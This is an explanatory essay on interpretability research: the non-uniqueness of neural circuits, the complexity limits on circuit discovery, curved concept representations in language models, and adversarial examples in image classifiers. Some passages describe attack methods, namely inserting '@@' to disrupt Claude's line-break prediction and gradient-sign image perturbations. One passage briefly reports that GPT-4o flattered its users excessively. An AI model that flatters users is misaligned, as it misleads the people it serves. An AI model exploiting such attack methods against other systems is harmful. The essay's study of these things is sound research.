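Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a whole language model, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of small groups of neurons. The study followed up on a demonstration by Goodfire in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", then answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. The chosen neurons therefore matter, but the demonstration doesn't show whether all 18 are needed or whether removing a different set would have had the same effect.

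Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and gave them to three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question that a model answered correctly and with some confidence, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one, for example "France" above "Paris". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

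Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

This does not have to mean that the model contains two separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so they may work like votes. In a single close election, many different groups of voters could each have changed the result by switching sides. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model favoured its original answer by a small margin, but in only 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the cutoff between small and large margins was chosen after looking at some of the data.

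Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a poor control can produce a false explanation. In a smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27 percent. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, so the 12 seemed to hold knowledge about capitals. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, and the model depended on that constant signal.

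### Two analysts, one model

Automated methods that search for circuits among the connections between a model's components can return different circuits for the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a simple copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later, after A B C, has to produce D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each item occurred in the training data, and added a mixed set. They then ran ACDC, a method that removes connections when doing so has little effect, three times for each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

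Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable sign that the models copy rare items in a special way, although the circuits for rare and common items had different connections. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained six small networks to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. They conclude that the search method picks one of many interchangeable circuits, much as each training run produces one of many possible feature dictionaries.

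Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, challenges the idea that such differences are harmless. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who studied the same model with the same software would file compatible statements.

The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to disable a component, how to score a circuit and how large the circuit may be. Every option came from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the computation was spread.

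Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement (41 percent) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28 percent) to a few components, mainly in late layers. Requiring everyone to score circuits the same way reduced the disagreement to 59 percent, and none of the other six choices made as much difference.

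Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only which layers they emphasised, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38 percent of pairs of random circuits. The search methods therefore produce more agreement than chance, but not enough for two auditors to rely on.

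As evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, Mahale reports that the median pair had only 4 percent of its connections in common. This figure is hard to interpret because about 18 percent of the pairs consist of a circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000, and such a pair can share at most 0.1 percent.

Mahale also recorded which examples each circuit got right and compared the circuits with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two circuits succeed on exactly the same examples and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. This is the stronger of the two pieces of evidence, since exact substitutes would make the same mistakes. But the smallest circuits, which make up a third of the sample, were right on only about half of the examples, so they hardly count as rival explanations of the behaviour. The largest circuits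 were right about 95 percent of the time and agreed on 92 percent of the examples, so their low kappa reflects a few mistakes on different examples. Small differences between two versions of one mechanism could also produce that pattern.

The two studies are compatible because one used a single method and changed the inputs, while the other kept the task fixed and changed the method. Mahale also tested only one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit that met the threshold. A replication on a second model is planned.

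Some of the variation that Mahale measured should disappear with better evidence. Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, for example, gives a reason to distrust explanations that rest only on setting neurons to zero. When researchers show that a method is misleading, analysts have one fewer defensible choice. Underdetermination in the strict sense is the variation that would remain among methods that passed every such check.

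### Living with more than one explanation

Researchers can require an explanation to pass several different tests instead of making one test stricter. The explanation might have to reproduce the behaviour on its own, predict what happens when each part fails, hold for new inputs, and turn up again when someone repeats the search. In the network with six components, *v1* passes the first of these tests and fails the second. An explanation that lists all six components and which ones cancel out passes both, but it is longer. No combination of tests can distinguish *v2* from *v3*, but researchers don't need to choose between them because they are exact copies.

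Another response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network well enough for their purpose. By this standard, both readings of the XOR circuit are acceptable, as are two circuits that support the same predictions. The drawback is that people must decide in advance what they want to predict. An engineer who needs only the yes-or-no answer can use either reading, but the two may no longer be interchangeable if someone connects another component to *h1*.

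An auditor can also still report something when several explanations are acceptable. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Mahale proposes that anyone who files an explanation should also report the share of defensible analyses that lead to the same statement. Even the loosest standard Mahale considered would require 80 percent, about twice the share of the most common statement in the study.

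### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Exhaustive tests soon become impossible as the number of neurons grows. Yavuz's 12 neurons had 4,096 subsets, but 40 would have about a trillion, and 300 would have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A clever method might avoid checking every subset, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that no efficient method can work for every network, provided that a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true.

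Given a network, an input and a number *u*, is there a circuit of at most *u* neurons that produces the same output as the full network? A proof connects this question with a well-known puzzle. Given a list of people and of who knows whom, is there a group of *k* people who all know one another? Every known method for solving this puzzle can become impractically slow as the list grows.

Adolfi and colleagues showed how to turn any such list into a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances, and two more. They chose the weights so that a working circuit of *k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2* neurons exists exactly when the group of *k* people exists. For a group of five, that is 5 + 10 + 2, or 17 neurons. A fast method that found small circuits in every network would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems that computer scientists have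 failed to solve efficiently for decades. These problems are called NP-hard, and the conjecture P ≠ NP implies that none of them has an efficient general solution.

Finding a circuit that is nearly as small as possible can also be hard. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under the same conjecture, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or as close to it in percentage terms as we like. They use these results to criticise the hope that artificial networks will be easy to understand because researchers can observe and change everything in them. A question may require just as many experiments even when access to every weight makes each one easy.

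*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) later extended the analysis to many other questions. Keeping the network shallow doesn't generally make these questions easier. Finding a small circuit that works for all inputs is even harder than finding one for a single input. But finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another is easy, so labelling neurons is much easier than finding circuits.

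Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is also easy. The full network works and an empty one does not, so if we remove the components one by one, the circuit must stop working at some point. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 steps for a million components. The circuit just before that point works and certainly needs the next component to be removed, but it may also contain many components it doesn't need.

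According to Adolfi and colleagues, common methods such as ACDC are good at finding circuits of this weaker kind, which would explain why the circuits they find are often larger than necessary and vary with the settings. In the six-component network, for example, a method that removes one component at a time can delete only *v6*, because removing any other component changes the output. It stops with five components, although one would have been enough.

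All these proofs concern the worst case, showing that any efficient method will fail on some networks. Adolfi and colleagues designed the networks in the proofs to encode a hard puzzle, and training may never produce anything similar. Airlines and factories solve NP-hard scheduling problems every day, because their cases are often easier than the worst ones or because a good solution is enough. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests that they don't. They also show that the search for a circuit for a single input can be translated into a standard logic problem, which existing software often solves well in practice.

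If a network contains many working circuits, explanations are ambiguous, but they could be easier to find, because a search is more likely to come across one of the circuits. The proofs also do not imply that explanations must be long. A circuit of 17 neurons is hard to find, but it is small enough to study, and anyone can quickly check that it works on a single input.

### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

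In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott instead doubt that a short, faithful explanation of a large model exists. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph long, or about a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by about a billion to one. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They cite a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could decide whether a picture shows a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

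They add that summarizing a model loses the unusual cases first. A summary can describe what the model normally does, but much of the model's size may serve to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and those situations are often the dangerous ones. They compare AI models to the weather and to living things, which scientists mostly study through large-scale patterns rather than particle by particle.

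The networks that add numbers partly confirm this reasoning. They can be explained in a few lines, and a one-line program could replace them. Nobody has found a similarly short program for recognising pedestrians or writing essays, which is a good reason to expect a full explanation of those abilities to be long.

The argument is weaker against explanations that answer a single question. Saying that an encyclopaedia lists its articles in alphabetical order is short, faithful and useful, although it compresses none of the articles. Likewise, a researcher might explain how a model looks up facts without listing the facts. People can also use explanations too large to hold in mind at once, as engineers do with the drawings of an aircraft, if the parts interact in limited and known ways. Hendrycks and Hiscott deny that AI models are like this, describing them as systems of countless weak connections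 in which the behaviour of the whole doesn't follow from a few parts taken separately.

Their evidence includes a 2023 study of Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers found a group of components involved in a single task, but the components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The study shows that the explanation was incomplete and took months to find, but not that a complete one would have been too long to use.

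Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change properties such as honesty. These patterns may be more useful than circuits, but they are also summaries. A direction that tracks honesty in most conversations can fail in an unusual one, so the objection about lost cases also applies to this method.

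Potts replies to the general claim that explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on understanding those. He concedes that current methods may never provide the necessary insight, and concludes that researchers should look for better ones.

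His comparison supports a more modest goal than a complete explanation. Biologists have no short, faithful account of a whole cell, yet they understand some mechanisms well enough to develop drugs. Adolfi and colleagues' results also weaken his first point, since they show that a system can be closed, deterministic and completely visible and still be hard to search efficiently.

Potts has a stronger answer to the claim that interpretability has produced almost nothing useful. As early as 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for analysing image models to build a better one. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, later helped researchers design new kinds of language model. In both cases, a partial explanation was enough to suggest an improvement.

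Potts admits that he has no such success to report for safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

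## Days of the week on a circle: when researchers assumed the wrong shape for concepts

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary describes each feature as a single direction with a strength. Reading the entries one at a time makes sense only if each of the model's concepts has its own direction. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides the hypothesis into two claims: every representation in a language model lies along a line, and an activation is a sum of a few such representations. The paper disputes the first claim.

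The assumption was popular for good reasons. Researchers had found directions for latitude, people's birth years and whether a statement is true. If a concept is a direction, researchers can read it with a weighted sum and change it by adding a multiple of the direction.

A line works well for anything that comes in degrees, but poorly for the days of the week, because a line has two ends and the week repeats. If Monday is at 1 and Sunday at 7, they are as far apart as two days can be, even though Monday comes right after Sunday.

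### A week in two dimensions

A circle solves this problem. We number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and place day *d* at the angle 2π*d*/7, which puts neighbouring days 51.4 degrees apart.

| Day | *d* | Angle | Coordinates | Four days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) | Friday |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) | Saturday |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) | Sunday |
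| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) | Monday |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) | Tuesday |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) | Wednesday |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) | Thursday |

"Four days later" is a rotation by 4 × 51.4, or about 205.7 degrees, from any starting day. The small networks that add numbers use circles in the same way.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has to describe these seven points. A dictionary with entries along the axes needs four entries, pointing right, left, up and down, because strengths can't be negative. Tuesday then takes a total strength of about 1.4 (0.62 to the right and 0.78 up). With one entry for each day, it takes a strength of only 1, so the penalty on strengths favours seven entries.

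Each of the seven entries would get an accurate label, such as "Monday". But for any given day, one entry is active and the other six are not, and this would be true whatever order the days came in. The only record of their order is in the angles between the entries' directions, which someone reading the labels one by one doesn't see. "Four days later" also becomes seven separate rules, one for each starting day.

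### The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues reasoned that if a dictionary covers one shape with many entries, some of those entries should point in similar directions. They grouped the entries of existing GPT-2 dictionaries by the angles between them. They then rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time and plotted the directions in which the results varied most. One group of entries placed the seven days in order around a circle, and other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, also had circles for days and months.

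Anyone can plot two unrelated features against each other, so Engels and colleagues needed to define a feature that truly has two dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and dog breeds as an example of parts that don't occur together. The circle of days isn't reducible in either way. If one coordinate is 1, the other must be 0, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this kind of dependence. A straight line also passes through at most two of the seven points, so no choice of axes makes one coordinate zero on most days.

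Real activations meet such conditions only approximately. Engels and colleagues therefore scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 entries by how hard they were to split. The group for days of the week ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. Engels and colleagues then edited the activation for the starting day. They moved its point on the circle to another day's position and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers towards those for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they moved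 the point to positions on and off the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing. A model can therefore have a circle without being able to calculate with it. The interventions on the larger models show that the circle carries the starting day, but they don't show that the model rotates it. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama answers such questions with ordinary base-10 addition. Both findings could be right if the model reads the day from the circle, converts it to a number and adds.

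### Counting characters along a curve

Predicting line breaks is a more mundane task, but it provides better evidence that a model calculates with a curved representation. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. It receives words and word fragments with no information about how many letters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in prose rewrapped to widths of 15 to 150 characters.

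When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. It took six dimensions to capture 95 percent of the variation among them. Ten dictionary entries covered the curve, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. A linear probe could still predict the count, accounting for 98.5 percent of the variation, just as we can work out how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height above the ground. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the count is represented along a single direction.

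The model needs the curve to detect when a line is nearly full. Its attention layers compare two activations by transforming them and taking a dot product. If the character count and the line width were both numbers on a line, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 42 in a line of 50 and a count of 30 in a line of 70 would both give 2,100, although the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 40. With curves, the transformation can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the dot product largest when the line is almost full. Several parts of the attention layers do this with different offsets, and their combined output gives a precise estimate of the space left.

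Gurnee and colleagues tested the explanation with interventions. Deleting the six dimensions from an early layer made Claude's predictions much worse only where a line break came next. In another test, a line with a 50-character limit already held 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten. Claude predicted a line break. Replacing the six coordinates with the averages for other character counts changed whether Claude predicted the break.

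They also used the mechanism to find a way to mislead the model. Some of the attention components that attend to the last line break also respond to "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary sentence, without changing the line's length, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones came from code. Researchers who assumed that the model represented the count along a single direction would have had no reason to look for this error.

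### Twenty-three fragments of a rhyme

In May 2026, Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works, made the general case for curves in *The World Inside Neural Networks*, which describes a small model trained to predict the next picture of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve. Moving an activation along this curve moves the predicted car smoothly over the hills, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produces garbled pictures or makes the car jump to another place.

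Goodfire also found that a language model arranges words along a curve by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Twenty-three dictionary entries reconstruct the curve. Their labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history and the boundaries between XML tags, but none mentions rhyme.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, measured this fragmentation in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years. Ideally, the same few entries would be active at every point on a shape and serve as its axes. In all five types of autoencoder they tried, the shape was spread over many partly redundant entries. Grouping entries by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, can miss such shapes because, for example, entries that serve as axes may be perpendicular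 and so look unrelated. Grouping entries by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other worked better.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves explain several known failures of dictionaries, including their instability, because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into pieces. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much of the instability it explains. The character count is an exception, since Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided its curve in much the same way. They suspect that the start of the line provides a fixed point from which to divide the curve. Bhalla and colleagues also admit that calling these shapes "manifolds", as is usual, is "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

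### Shapes that come from the text or the plot

A circle in a model's activations may only reflect how people write. January and March appear together in text about as often as June and August do, once we allow for how common each name is. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, express this as a formula for how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other:

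*P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)*

*P(i)* and *P(j)* are the frequencies of the two words, and *C* depends only on the time between the months. Karkada and colleagues prove that, when this holds, a simple word-embedding model gives each month coordinates that are cosines and sines of the time of year. The first two coordinates form a circle, and the later ones add ripples. Such a model learns only from counts of which words occur together and never answers questions about dates, yet its circle closely matches the one in large language models.

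The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained two months. Many other words vary with the season, and their patterns are enough to put the months in order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and uses it to explain a sphere on which language models represent objects in the night sky.

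This work explains where circles come from, but not whether a model uses them. A circle alone is therefore poor evidence of an algorithm for calendar arithmetic, as the GPT-2 results already suggested, so the interventions on Mistral and Claude matter much more than the plots.

The method of plotting can also create structure. Gurnee and colleagues constructed 150 points around a ring, each similar to its near neighbours and unrelated to the rest, and compressed them into five dimensions. The compressed ring rippled much like the curve in Claude, so we should expect ripples whenever a long sequence has to fit into a few dimensions. The evidence for the circles doesn't come only from plots. *Context Is King* (2026) compared a statistical test for rings with four other measures, including the models' behaviour and a method for detecting holes in a cloud of points, and found that they agreed.

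### A ring or seven points

A stronger objection concerns the space between the days. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft and colleagues fitted smooth curves through the average activations for each day in Llama 3.1 8B. Distances along these curves matched differences in the model's output better than straight-line distances did. But a fitted curve also passes through points between the averages, where there may be no real activations. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim asked whether those points represent anything in the model.

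When they moved an activation in an early layer around the ring in equal steps, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes because they intervened close to the output, where little computation remains.

Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In sentences where the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equal move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours,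 so the model does represent the time of day, but outside the ring.

Sentences that left the day uncertain didn't produce activations between two days either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre along the line from one day's position. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shifts that the preceding words caused for all seven days alike.

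These results correct the idea that days lie on a continuous circle, but they don't restore the earlier idea of one direction per concept, because seven points in calendar order still need two dimensions. Days are also unusually likely to be represented as separate points, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

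### A gap in the theory, with familiar concepts

The models' concepts in these cases, days of the week and the length of a line, were familiar. But the researchers' theory of how networks represent things lacked the idea that one concept can take the form of a shape in several dimensions.

When researchers assume the wrong shape for a concept, it can be mistaken for one that the model has and people lack. Before anyone notices the rhyme, the 23 dictionary entries on Goodfire's curve could pass for evidence of an alien category. Once researchers have the right shape, an ordinary word describes what varies along it. If the concept were unfamiliar to people, researchers could know its exact shape and still have no such word. A jumble of dictionary entries is therefore weak evidence of a concept beyond human understanding until researchers have ruled out a mistake about its shape.

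The discovery of the circle in GPT-2 came mostly from a new idea. Another researcher had already trained the dictionaries, and Engels and colleagues found the circle by looking at the entries in groups. The idea had precedents, since researchers already knew of circles in small networks that add numbers, and Bricken and colleagues had speculated about curved features in 2023.

Data played a larger part in the study of line lengths. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress, partly because they were looking for a quantity along a single direction. The dictionary method also assumes one direction per concept, but its entries had overlapping ranges, which suggested a curve. Better labels for individual entries would not have been enough to show this, because each entry covers only part of the curve. Similarly, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold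 in Open LLMs* found that automatic labels often miss the part that such entries play in counting.

Researchers could recognise these shapes because they already knew the order of the days and could count the characters in a line. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their approach becomes difficult when nobody knows which quantity to measure along the curve. Bhalla and colleagues' grouping method doesn't require knowing the quantity in advance, and it found a curve nobody had been looking for. That curve also tracks something people have words for, the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable shapes. Eight groups of GPT-2 entries scored higher than the days of the week, and the researchers say they may be failing to interpret some of the high-scoring groups.

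## Adversarial patterns that image classifiers use and people do not see

The concepts in the earlier cases, such as days, rhymes and V shapes, turned out to be familiar, but image classifiers may use some that are foreign to people. A classifier can recognise a panda in a photograph, then label the photograph "gibbon" after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers call an image altered this way an adversarial example. In 2019, a group at MIT presented evidence that such changes exploit patterns that people do not see but that help predict what a picture shows.

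### How a tiny change flips the answer

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, uses 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per picture. During training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. An attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates how a small change in each pixel value would affect the error. The result, one number per pixel value, is called the gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced an attack that uses only the signs of these numbers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

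*x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error at x)*

The attacker changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the error. To push the image towards a particular wrong class, the attacker computes the error as if that class were correct and changes each pixel in the direction that lowers it.

Each change is tiny, but there are thousands of them, and they all shift the classifier's scores in the same direction. Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is 2 points higher than its score for "frog", and raising any pixel value by 1 would raise or lower this lead by 0.1. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.01, each in the direction that reduces the lead, lowers it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 3.1 points, and the answer becomes "frog". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the lead by only 0.06.

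*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts how such an attack made GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, classify the panda as a gibbon. Another network in the 2014 study misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Later attacks take many small steps instead of one, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change below a limit.

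### Training on dogs labelled "frog"

Many researchers regarded adversarial examples as faults in the networks, which better training might remove. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks had instead learned something true about the pictures. They define a feature *f* as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. For two classes, with *y* equal to 1 for one and −1 for the other, they measure:

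*usefulness = average of y × f(x)*

*robust usefulness = average of y × f(x + δ), where δ is the most harmful permitted change to each image*

A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive and its robust usefulness is negative. For features that are weighted sums of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that robust usefulness equals usefulness minus ε times the feature's sensitivity to changes. A feature with a usefulness of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 2 has a robust usefulness of −0.4 when ε is 0.5. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

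Training rewards a network only for correct answers, so the network has no reason to prefer ears or tails to any other pattern that predicts equally well. To find out whether non-robust patterns are enough to classify pictures, Ilyas and colleagues carried out the following experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned every training image a wrong class by moving one place along the list of classes, so that every dog became a frog and every cat a deer.
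3. They altered each image slightly to make the classifier choose the wrong class. To a person, the dog still looked like a dog.
4. They labelled the altered image with the wrong class.
5. They trained a new classifier on these images and labels alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The largest permitted change, spread evenly over the image, would shift each pixel value by about 2 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. In another version, the researchers chose each wrong class at random.

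A classifier that learned from what people can see would call every dog a frog and get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. To check for this, Ilyas and colleagues also scored some classifiers against shifted labels, which count "frog" as the right answer for a dog. As a control, they repeated the procedure with alterations computed from a robust classifier, which had been trained on attacked images with their correct labels (adversarial training).

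| Training images | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | |
| Altered images, random wrong classes | 63.3% | |
| Altered images, next class in the list | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Control: same, but alterations computed from a robust classifier | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The classifier trained only on mislabelled photographs, such as dogs labelled "frog", was right on 43.7 percent of ordinary photographs, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It followed the invisible patterns more often than the visible animals. In the control, the alterations contained no strong patterns of this kind, and the new classifier learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. On larger photographs in nine classes, accuracy was 64.4 percent when each training label was the next class and 87.9 percent when the labels were chosen at random.

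This looked like strong evidence of features beyond human concepts. The patterns helped networks classify new photographs, so they weren't accidents of the training set. Networks with other architectures could learn them too, which would explain why an image that fools one network often fools another. A person looking through the training images would see only wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues called the features incomprehensible to humans and concluded that explanations of a model that relies on them cannot be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. If they are right, better methods of interpretation would not remove the obstacle.

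### The discussion in Distill

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test the claims and published six comments. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the main results held up. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both previously sceptical, each reproduced the experiment with relabelled images, and the disagreement was about what its result means.

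A change too faint to see can still consist of something familiar. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) points out that turning a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. A new classifier could then learn that blue suggests a plane. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much such familiar clues contribute by training a simple classifier that could use only robust features. It classified 23.5 percent of ordinary photographs correctly after training with the random labels, but only 6.8 percent, below chance, after training with the next-class labels. Familiar clues therefore explain part of the random-label result, but Goh found no sign that they contribute to the next-class result.

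Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model only on unaltered images with wrong labels, and it also did better than chance on correctly labelled ones. Wrong labels can carry information if a model chose them. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that mistakes a horse on grass for a frog because of the green background. A second model trained on that mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which is often right. The original result is harder to explain this way, since the next-class rule labels every dog "frog", whatever the background.

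Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. He altered images to fool one network while keeping ten others correct. The altered images fooled their target 99.3 percent of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 1.7 percent of the time, whereas images from an ordinary attack fooled the new network 82.5 percent of the time. When he used his images in the relabelling experiment, the resulting classifier scored 2.8 percent against the correct labels and 70.8 percent against shifted ones, because it had learned only what people could see.

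Nakkiran trained a network to tell almost completely black images from almost completely white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule could still classify these images correctly after huge changes to them, but the network memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped nearly every answer. So a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile pattern to exploit. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the networks' faults won't remove them all.

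The comments also gave some idea of what the useful patterns might be. Goh looked for a single useful but non-robust feature in a simple model that separates trucks from frogs, and at first found none. Fine detail, which changes from one pixel to the next, was both fragile and a poor guide to the class. But he could build a useful non-robust feature by adding up many poor ones. Majority voting shows why this can work. If 1,000 independent clues each favour the right one of two classes 52 percent of the time, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time, but an attacker who can push every clue slightly can reverse it.

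If the patterns are like this, they consist of many clues rather than one strange concept. Each clue might be as ordinary as a slight contrast between neighbouring pixels, and an explanation would fail because the list is so long, which would be a limit of size. Goh also found that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, so the definition doesn't guarantee a new kind of pattern. However, Goh notes that the next-class experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation.

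### Patterns that suit one kind of training

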